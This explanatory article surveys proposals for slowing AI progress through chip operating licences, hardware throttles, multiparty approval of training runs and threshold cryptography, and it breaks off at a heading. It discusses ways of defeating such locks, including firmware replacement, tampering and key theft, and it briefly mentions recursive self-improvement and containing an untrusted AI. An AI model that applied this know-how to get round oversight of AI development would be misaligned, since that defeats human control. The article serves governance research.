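# Compute throttles and cryptographic approval keys as ways to slow rapid AI capability gain

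## How a technical limit could slow AI progress

Compute throttles and cryptographic approval keys are two kinds of technical limit on how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain new abilities. "Compute" means computing power, including specialised chips and the work they do. A throttle makes some step in building an AI system slower or more expensive. A key gate blocks the step until someone who holds the right cryptographic key approves it. Researchers have proposed such limits for chips, the links between chips, model training and finished models. Most of the proposals remain designs or small demonstrations. They are all meant to keep AI capability from rising faster than developers and governments can test new systems and respond to the results.

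### What makes AI systems more capable

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual word and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction slightly. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on two numbers. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference.

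Training compute has been the most visible driver of progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, reported in 2024 that the compute behind leading AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years and was doubling about every six months. It also described "scaling laws", the finding in many areas of AI that performance on the training task improves predictably as compute grows. Each step up in capability needs multiplicatively more compute, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, compute doubles every six months, and nothing else changes, a company that loses half its chips falls six months behind, and one that loses nine tenths falls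 about twenty months behind.

Researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets per unit of compute, by finding ways to reach the same result with fewer FLOP. Gains in efficiency multiply gains in compute, so three times the compute with methods three times as efficient does what once took nine times the compute. A limit on chips restricts only the growth in compute, and efficiency may be contributing more at present. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, who thinks that efficiency gains, more than absolute compute, make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Some powerful systems also need little compute. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which outdid humans at predicting protein structures after fewer than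 10²³ operations of training, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the initial training. The model attempts problems whose answers a program or another model can grade, and further training strengthens whatever produced the good attempts. Inference compute can improve a finished model's answers without changing its parameters, by letting it work longer on a question or try many times and keep the best answer. The boundary between training and inference is blurry. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts the practice attempts of reinforcement learning as inference, along with the work of coding agents inside the company. A rule that counted only pretraining FLOP would leave out all of this compute. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations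 for AI policy*, people outside the companies also have a poor understanding of how much each driver contributes, which makes it hard to predict what a limit on any one of them would do.

### Why some people fear a sudden jump

The worry is about AI systems that do AI research. If a model finds better training methods, its successor may find more of them, and sooner. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines this as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had not reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A three-month safety test is of limited use if two new generations of model arrive in the meantime.

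Internal figures from OpenAI illustrate how abruptly the pace of AI progress can change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports how well its models predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

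Drops of that size have brought new abilities before. According to OpenAI, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a score of about 0.99, and GPT-4 could reason productively step by step at about 0.91. What the company calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki stressed that nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, and he concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

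The figures come from a single company that measured its models on its own code, and the steep part of the curve covers less than a year. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The curve is therefore good evidence that progress can speed up suddenly, but rather weak evidence that AI systems have begun to drive it. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capability at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. They similarly see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it much less clear how far that automation would speed up everything else.

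Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, is more alarmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

### Throttles and key gates

Larsen and Dean observe that anything that slows AI development must either reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. A throttle does one of these by a set amount. Larsen and Dean propose one under which companies would use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to improve capabilities and the rest to serve customers or study safety. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway period of AI-driven AI progress, by a year.

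A key gate blocks a step until somebody approves it, after which the step can go ahead at full speed. Somebody must therefore judge which runs or models deserve approval, and people who agree on the need to slow down disagree about how much to rely on such judgements. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants governments to be able to block training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that power but prefers compute caps as the main tool, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgement calls. Setting a cap requires only choosing a number. However, Lifland's own group, the AI Futures Project, concedes in *How to pace the US frontier* that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak, when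 the time is least useful.

Where a limit acts matters as much as its type. Anthropic delayed a training run in 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In Lifland's model a six-week delay to pretraining, with other research carrying on, pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Either type of limit can act at any of four places:

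| Where it acts | As a throttle | As a key gate |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | Caps the operations a chip performs per second | Keeps the chip idle until it receives a signed licence |
| The training run | Caps the chips or chip-hours a run may use | Lets the run start only after the required parties sign |
| The model's parameters | Makes it expensive to train a finished model further | Encrypts the parameters, so that only key holders can use the model |
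| The network between chips | Slows the links | Opens fast links across large groups of chips only after approval |

The least obvious place for a limit is the network between chips. A frontier training run spreads its work over tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow links would hold back a very large run but leave small jobs mostly unaffected. Heim and colleagues suggested exporting chips that can form fast connections with only a small number of others, though they noted that no such chips existed at the time. They also described a "start switch" for training runs, with several parties sharing control through cryptography. They called the idea speculative but cited a precedent in permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

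### Keys, signatures and attestation

A basic key gate needs only the cryptography that phones already use to check software updates. The phone's manufacturer generates a pair of mathematically linked numbers, keeps one (the private key) secret, and builds the other (the public key) into every phone. Before sending out an update, the manufacturer reduces the file to a short fingerprint and uses the private key to compute a digital signature from it. The phone makes its own fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has altered even one character, the check fails and the phone does not install the update. The public key does not need to be secret, because working out the private key from it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

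Secure boot applies the same check each time the phone starts. A small program fixed in the hardware verifies the signature on the first piece of software before running it, that piece verifies the next, and so on until the operating system is running. Attestation lets an outsider check the result. For example, a bank may want to check that its app is running on an unmodified phone. The bank's server sends a random number, and a protected part of the phone returns a signed statement containing that number and the fingerprints of the software that has loaded. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old statement as a current one.

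An operating licence for an AI chip would work like a signed phone update, with a regulator in place of the manufacturer. The licence is a signed message that allows one particular chip a stated number of operations or a stated period of work. The chip checks the signature, then meters its own computation against the allowance. Secure boot protects the software that does the checking, and the regulator can use attestation to check which program a chip is running.

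Approval keys and attestation provide limited guarantees. A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key, but a chip cannot detect whether that person stole it or signed under pressure. Attestation identifies software but does not show what it is used for, and the same training program can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on the data.

### What happens when no key arrives

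Designers of a key gate have to decide what a chip does if approval never arrives, whether because the regulator refused it or because a cable broke. A gate that fails closed stops the chip from computing, while one that fails open lets it continue as if approved. Designers of electronic door locks face the same choice for power cuts, when a vault should stay locked but a fire exit should open.

A limit meant to hold against an unwilling operator is close to useless if it fails open, meaning that chips keep running when they lose contact with the regulator, because the operator need only cut that contact. If chips fail closed, they stop when their licences expire, so a regulator can bring about a slowdown by not renewing the licences and doesn't have to get a stop command to the data centre. However, a fault in the licensing office, or an attack on it, could affect everyone who depends on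 the chips, halting hospital software along with the training run that the licence was meant to control. As a compromise, a throttle could cut a chip without a valid licence to a fraction of its speed, enough for everyday services but too little for a frontier training run.

### From encrypted containment to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

These ideas predate the current concern about AI. In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed containing an untrusted AI program by running it entirely in encrypted form, and in 2017 Andrew Trask demonstrated a small neural network that learned while encrypted. Others imagined chips that would work only while an outside authority kept supplying keys, and from 2024 researchers published more detailed designs for chips that need signed licences. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made the general request to the US government in an open letter, "Pacing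 the Frontier".

The letter launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had 1,224. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Trask calculated that the signatories included nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's. The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development at the frontier,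 but did not ask for a slowdown now.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the wording played down the danger and doubted that security measures could constrain a self-improving system at all. Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that many people like the idea of pacing but nobody knows how it would work.

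The letter specifies no mechanism, and the proposals that followed it rely mostly on people. Larsen and Dean propose that independent auditors verify each company's records of how it uses its chips. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee. Throttles and key gates would shift part of that work to hardware and cryptography, so a limit could hold even if a company's records were false.

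## Chips that need signed licences to run at full speed

Under offline licensing, an AI chip would work at full speed only while it held a valid operating licence, a small file that the owner could load without connecting the chip to the internet. A smuggled chip would become useless when its licence ran out. The control would be built into the chip because a company that wants to escape a limit on AI training can falsify its records far more easily than it can rebuild its chips. Researchers at two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, proposed the idea in 2024, after the US government asked for technical ways to support its export controls on AI chips.

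### One licence from request to expiry

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that chipmakers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a hardware version that uses much the same cycle.

A chip starts up with an allowance of zero. It generates a long random number, called a nonce because the chip uses it only once, and the owner sends the nonce and the chip's identity number to the licensing authority. If the data centre has no internet connection, the owner could email them from another building. The authority then decides whether this owner may run this chip. Petrie leaves open who the authority should be, but thinks it should probably not be the chipmaker, because a chipmaker might avoid refusing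 customers for fear of bad publicity.

If the authority approves, it signs a licence containing the chip's identity number, the nonce and an allowance. The chip verifies the signature with its built-in public key, checks that the identity number and nonce match its own, and adds the allowance to its meter. Without the nonce, an owner could load the same licence repeatedly.

The firmware version can use serial numbers instead of nonces. The chip records the number of each licence it uses and then accepts only higher numbers. An owner can load several licences in advance, which prevents interruptions but also lets the owner save up licences and keep the chip at full speed during a slowdown. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue new licences only after attestation shows that the chip has used the old ones.

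The meter counts down as the chip works. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Nvidia's A100 chip, which runs at 1,410 million cycles a second, would use these up in a little over eight days. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence. An owner who switches the chip off early loses the rest of the allowance, because saving the balance without power would require rewritable memory that the owner could not alter.

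### How much a lapse would slow a training run

A US executive order, issued in 2023 and since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the government. A run of that size would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the licences lapsed at the start and the chips fell to 1 per cent of their speed, the run would take about eight years. The developer would need ten million chips at the reduced speed to finish in 29 days.

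A refusal to renew has no effect until the existing allowances run out. With one-day licences, the company completes about a twenty-ninth of the run before its chips slow down, while with thirty-day licences, all issued just before the start, it completes the whole run. Short licences let the regulator slow the chips sooner, but leave less time to repair a broken connection before legitimate work stops. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback.

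Petrie's chips stop altogether when their allowance runs out. *Crypto-fed Computation*, an earlier and rougher sketch by Anthony Aguirre, suggested that slowing chips to a low rate might be better in some cases. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, worked out how a chip could slow down on command. An AI chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, so delaying the fetches slows the arithmetic too. Some of their throttles shrink the L2 cache, a memory shared by all the chip's processing cores, while others delay its responses or limit how many it sends. Another restricts access to the small memories inside the cores. In simulations of an A100, cutting one of these resources to an eighth of its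 normal level, or making the cache eight times slower to respond, reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. Each throttle needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible addition, and takes full effect within a small fraction of a second.

How much a throttle slows a chip depends on the task. Delaying the cache cut the speed at which a language model generates an answer by 80 per cent, but the speed at which it processes the question by only 3 per cent. Shrinking the cache mainly slowed the processing of the question instead. These cache limits mostly slowed six other programs, in fields such as graphics and scientific computing, much less than they slowed language models, whereas switching off processing cores slowed nearly everything. A regulator could therefore slow AI work on a chip while leaving the chip useful for other purposes.

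Ma and colleagues simulated inference, not training. If training also slowed by 80 per cent, the 29-day run would take 145 days, a serious delay but far short of eight years. Slowing the chip to 1 per cent of full speed would require several throttles at once, and most of the pairs they tried overlapped, so the second throttle added less than it would have alone. A cruder way to reach the same average speed would be to let the chip run for one second in every hundred.

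### What a meter can count

A licence has to state its allowance in some unit. Each of the available units misses something:

| Quantity | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been running | How much computation it did in that time, and for what purpose |
| FLOP | How much arithmetic the chip did | Whether the arithmetic trained a model or ran one, and which other chips worked on the same model |
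| Network traffic | Whether the chip is working closely with many others | Work that stays on one chip or in a small group |
| Power use | How busy a whole data centre is | Whether the load is AI or, for example, a climate simulation |

Petrie chose clock cycles for the firmware version because every AI chip can count them and he only wanted to switch chips on or off. His hardware version deducts one unit for each operation it allows. Ansari (2026) surveys twenty hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and reports that Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, already counts FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and network traffic. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

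Even an accurate count on one chip reveals little about a model. In the example above, each chip performs only 10²¹ FLOP, so a regulator must add up reports from all 100,000 chips, without counting any work twice, to get the total. The total still does not show what the computation was for. Ansari reports that classifiers that examine power use, memory and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work. No published study gives the false-alarm rate for detection by power use alone.

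### Where each design puts the lock

Aguirre, who wrote that this was not his area of expertise, described three ways of giving a chip permission to compute. In the coin-fed scheme, the chip must destroy tokens from its cryptocurrency wallet to keep computing. The payments appear on a public ledger, so one organisation can monitor the chips while another controls them. Aguirre did not know how reliably a chip could distinguish a real payment from a faked confirmation.

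His signed-message scheme pairs many chips with a separate hardware controller. A chip signs a request for a certain number of computations, and the controller signs its answer. The technology is familiar, but the chip's communication software would need to be extremely secure. In the many-keys scheme, the manufacturer builds a list of fingerprints into the chip. Each secret number that matches a fingerprint unlocks a fixed amount of computation and works only once. The scheme is simple enough to build directly into circuits, but the length of the list limits how much the chip can ever compute.

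Petrie's designs most resemble the signed messages, with the controller moved to the regulator's office. His firmware version's main advantage is that the H100 may already have the hardware it needs. According to Nvidia's documentation, the chip verifies its firmware and rejects outdated versions, which implies that it also contains a small memory that owners cannot easily alter. The documentation does not give the amount of free space, but Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are unused. That number limits how short each licence can be. If recording a licence takes one bit and a chip has sixty bits to last five years, each licence must run for a month, which is long enough for the 29-day training run to finish. Petrie's alternative, in which the chip requests each licence with a fresh nonce, needs no such record but makes the system more complex.

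Embedded off-switches spread the lock across the whole chip. Petrie proposes thousands of small security blocks, each of which generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. A circuit that checks signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates. Assuming four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates that the whole block would need roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

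One successful attack is usually enough to compromise a computer system, but the large number of blocks means an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they control. Petrie would also mix several kinds of block on one chip, in case somebody breaks the cryptography behind one of them. One kind uses no cryptography and only checks for secret bits that the authority shares with the chip in advance, much like Aguirre's many keys. The blocks also have practical drawbacks. They complicate the chip's layout, a fault in them could lock out a legitimate user, and each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes of data out of the building, which may worry the operators of isolated data centres.

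*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called FlexHEG, in which a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside the same sealed enclosure. This "guarantee processor" can read all the instructions and data that pass in either direction. Because it is programmable, it can apply more selective rules than a simple meter. For example, it could require a licence only for jobs above a certain amount of computation. It could also combine signed reports from many chips into a statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

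The guarantee processor would block the chip unless it installed a signed firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Withholding the update would therefore have the same effect as refusing a licence, but would take longer. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure. No published work yet shows how much speed a chip loses when everything it sends and receives passes through another processor. Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, where data centres cooperate, and reserving sealed enclosures for cases that need more assurance.

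### Attacks and the designers' replies

Unlocking one chip gains an attacker little, since a frontier training run needs tens of thousands. Petrie therefore designed the embedded off-switches mainly to withstand a secret project that has about a billion dollars and tries to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He treats a government that openly attacks chips in its possession as a harder case.

An attacker who could replace the chip's firmware would defeat any lock that exists only in firmware. To prevent this, the designers rely on secure boot and a counter that can only go up, which blocks older firmware versions. But if the manufacturer ever signs a flawed version, chips that have not updated past it stay vulnerable, so Petrie wants thorough testing before each release and an outside review of the design. FlexHEG's compulsory updates would limit how long attackers could exploit a flaw.

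Physical tampering means altering the circuits or disturbing them so that a check gives the wrong result. Petrie accepts that his firmware version is vulnerable to tampering, but expects the necessary equipment to be expensive and hard to use reliably on thousands of chips. In the embedded design, the security circuits sit next to the circuits they control, so an attempt to cut out one is likely to ruin the other. FlexHEG relies on its enclosure for protection. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its secret keys, and it can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, also considered a self-destruct mechanism that would trigger whenever the power failed, even if the cause was only a flat battery.

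Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can issue unlimited licences that the chips will accept. To reduce this risk, Petrie recommends keeping the key in specialised secure hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. An attacker might also destroy the key. If no copy survived, the chips would eventually stop permanently, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup must also be guarded. The chipmaker's own signing key needs the same protection, because anyone who has it can approve firmware without the lock.

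In a supply-chain attack, somebody hides a weakness in a chip's design or introduces one at the factory, before the chip reaches its owner. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the entire FlexHEG design so that rival governments could each inspect hardware they all had to trust.

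These replies have not settled the matter. Specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy met at a workshop in August 2024. The resulting report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), still listed protection against well-resourced tampering as an open problem, along with privacy, cost and the time needed for large-scale use. The replies also do not help with chips that have no lock. Aguirre expected people who did not want outside control to buy other hardware. Petrie and colleagues concede that some computing power will always escape, and they expect FlexHEG to govern only the most compute-intensive AI development.

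### Why a broken seal may be enough against states

The 2024 memo called for a device that no attack, however sophisticated, could bypass without destroying it. Perhaps no enclosure can meet that standard against a government with its own chip laboratories and unlimited time. Ansari argues instead for tamper evidence, which means that an attack may succeed but leaves a trace. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a government from diverting nuclear material but can make it likely that other governments find out.

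Tamper evidence is useful here because a government would need to unlock so many chips. If it secretly unlocked 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, it could finish the run in the earlier example in about 290 days. If every altered chip shows a trace and inspectors examine 50 chips at random, the chance that they miss all the altered ones is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. But inspectors could arrive too late, because a government that unlocked all 100,000 chips could complete the run between two monthly visits. FlexHEG could give an earlier warning, because opening the enclosure wipes the key the device uses to sign its reports, so the next report would not arrive.

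Detection deters a government only if it makes cheating not worthwhile. Petrie and colleagues tested this with a simple game-theoretic model of rival states that have agreed to restrain AI development. In the model, the agreement holds if fast detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning the AI race at or below 75 per cent, if the states put the risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race at 10 per cent or more, and if they value winning at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. At these thresholds, a 75 per cent chance of winning, times a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, times a prize worth 1.5, comes to about 1, so cheating is worth about as much as the existing balance of power. The thresholds are only as reliable as the model, and no government has published its own estimates of these quantities.

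Tamper evidence does not stop a government that breaks the seals openly and accepts the consequences. It is also little use against terrorists, who may not care about punishment. In both cases, the lock itself has to resist tampering.

### What exists and how long the rest would take

The 2024 memo predicted convincing FlexHEG prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that on-chip metering was technically plausible but still had no working prototype. Three months later, Ma and colleagues published throttles that ran only in a simulator. Some of the parts exist, such as the H100's secure boot and usage counters. Nvidia also sells chips with "confidential computing", which encrypts data to protect it from the machine's operator and can attest to which software is running. Petrie and colleagues think the first systems might reuse such parts, use a custom network card as the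 guarantee processor for a whole server, and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical protection.

A firmware lock could arrive soonest. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and that in the best case chipmakers could deploy it within a year, including on chips they had already sold. He thought the lock would probably be simpler to build than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to some of its products in 2021, which had to recognise a particular kind of work. The estimate is rough because he had no access to any chip's private details.

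New hardware takes much longer. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. A project that began in October 2026 would therefore reach wide coverage in five and a half to eight years, between 2032 and 2034.

The proportion of chips with a lock could rise faster than that once production began. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, half of all Nvidia computing power would be under licence after ten months and about 94 per cent after forty. Chips already in use would stay unlocked and keep their full computing power unless their owners installed a firmware update that added the lock. Where the law could not compel owners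 to install it, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips.

Chipmakers would also need a reason to take part. Petrie expects the strongest to be access to customers they cannot now sell to because of export controls. The rule would affect very little of the chip industry. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. Few firms would have to agree, because a handful of companies dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips. Ansari warns that this concentration will not last, and that a few firms may be able to put locks into nearly every advanced chip for only about as long as the locks would take to develop and spread.

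## Training runs that proceed only with several parties' approval

An operating licence lets a chip work for a stated time or number of operations, but the owner still chooses the task. Under multiparty control, the chips would start a particular training run only after several independent parties had signed for it, so no official or chief executive could launch it alone. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the idea had no prototype and rated it "speculative", the lowest of his four levels of feasibility.

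### From declaration to start

The "start switch" that Heim and colleagues described comes from a longer paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and colleagues (2024). Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes another version, and Petrie and colleagues describe a third. All three only outline the idea, but the parts would fit together roughly as follows.

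The developer writes a declaration that lists the training code, the data, the starting parameters and a budget in FLOP. The data may fill thousands of disks, so the declaration lists a hash, or short fingerprint, of each file. A program then hashes the whole declaration. The signatories study the declaration, and those who approve of the run sign its hash with their private keys. The signed message should also contain an expiry date and, as with an operating licence, a nonce to prevent reuse.

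Before a run starts, the hardware checks the signatures and compares the hashes of the code and data it has received with the declared ones. It then meters the run and stops it when the budget is used up. FlexHEG's guarantee processor could in principle do all this, though a simple meter could not. It would attach a signed "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it and which data the chip used. A developer might still do some of the computation elsewhere and load the results as if they were training data. Petrie and colleagues leave this problem open but think it is probably solvable.

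Engineers often fix faults or adjust settings partway through a long run. Any change to the declared code would change its hash and so require new signatures. The signatories could approve a range of settings in advance, but the wider the range, the less they know about what they are approving.

The signatories need other evidence to judge whether a run is safe. Belfield suggests that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators already do. He thinks the extra burden would be small because companies already plan frontier runs carefully and because only a few companies could carry them out, once or twice a year, when he wrote in September 2024. Reinforcement learning, which can continue in many rounds after pretraining, would need more frequent approvals.

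Signatories need enough detail to make a sensible decision, but the details of a training run are among a company's most valuable secrets. Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting what each signatory sees. They also suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof might show that a planned run stays below a compute limit without disclosing the model's design.

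### Who would hold the keys

The three proposals differ mainly in how much they leave open:

| Proposal | What needs approval | Who might approve it | How many must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | The riskiest large training runs and inference jobs | Regulators, independent auditors or an international body | All |
| Belfield | Frontier training runs on the most advanced chips | Not specified | All |
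| Petrie and colleagues | A particular run, or a whole class of activity | One or more authorities, or a group of governments | One, a majority or all |

Belfield includes multiparty control in a proposed international agreement on AI chips, partly to discourage smuggling, since a stolen chip would be of little use without the required signatures. If governments jointly controlled FlexHEG's rules, Petrie and colleagues would require any change to be signed by certain key states or by a large majority of the participants.

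Ansari compares multiparty control to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which requires two authorised people to act together to launch one. The comparison fits the procedure for giving approval better than the decision to approve. Launch officers confirm that an order is valid after someone above them has decided to launch. The signatories of a training run would have to decide for themselves whether it should proceed, perhaps as representatives of rival governments, using evidence that experts dispute.

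Sastry and colleagues see a political risk in shared control. It stops one reckless developer from endangering everyone else, but it also gives each party with a veto enormous power over a new technology. They note that well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked useful projects, including some that would have served the veto's purpose. A signatory could, for instance, block a run intended to produce a safer model. Sastry and colleagues therefore think multiparty control may be justified only in extreme circumstances.

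### Separate keys or one key in pieces

In a multisignature scheme, each holder has a private key and the chip stores the matching public keys. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chip starts the run once it has valid signatures from three of the five holders. The signatures show who approved the run, so the public or a court can hold those people responsible. But replacing a holder means updating the list of keys on every chip.

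Secret sharing divides a single private key into pieces. The standard method for a 3-of-5 rule relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The person who sets up the scheme chooses a random parabola whose height at *x* = 0 is 7, such as *y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*², and gives each of the five holders one point on it. The points are at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where the heights are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three holders can work out the parabola and find the 7. Two holders cannot, because many parabolas pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a prime, so that two pieces give no hint of the secret.

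If the holders of a divided key reassemble it to sign, whoever controls the computer they use could keep a copy and sign alone from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each holder use one piece of the key to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into a complete signature that the chip checks with a single public key. The group can replace a holder without changing the chips, but an ordinary threshold signature doesn't show which holders took part. Separate keys therefore seem better for approving runs, where accountability matters, while a divided key seems better for unlocking an encrypted model.

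### How many signatures to require

Corrupt holders might approve a run that they should have refused, and absent ones might hold up a run that everyone would have approved. Suppose there are five holders, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five corrupt holders. Deadlock also takes three holders, since the remaining two cannot reach a quorum. If each holder is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, the chance of deadlock is therefore also 0.9 per cent. Other rules trade one risk for the other:

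| Signatures required | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Belfield and Sastry and colleagues describe requiring unanimous approval. With five key holders, this would almost eliminate the chance of corruption, but about 40 per cent of requests would end in deadlock. With the same error rates, a two-person rule would have a 1 per cent chance of corruption and a 19 per cent chance of deadlock.

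These figures assume that the holders fail independently. If all five keep their keys in the same commercial product, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a flaw in it exposes every key, the risk of a corrupt quorum rises to 2.8 per cent under the 3-of-5 rule. Under the 5-of-5 rule it rises from 0.001 to 2 per cent, so unanimity loses most of its advantage. Five agencies of the same government would have a similar weakness, because one order could make them all sign.

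Ansari lists questions that no design has answered, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys, how much delay the process adds and what happens when a signatory does not respond. If silence counts as consent after a deadline, an attacker can get approval by keeping signatories offline, but if it counts as refusal, a signatory can block a run without giving a reason. Appointing deputies would make deadlock less likely but would add more keys to guard.

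A quorum of three holders could also approve a run without telling the other two, which would matter a great deal if the holders were governments. Petrie and colleagues point out that it is technically harder to prove that nobody has issued a licence than to prove that someone has, because the licence itself is proof that it exists.

The rule also needs a size threshold, or every small experiment would need signatures. But a threshold gives developers a reason to split a large project into jobs that each fall below it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that regulators collect basic information about all training runs and look for suspicious patterns, such as many similar runs at the same time.

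### Training in stages

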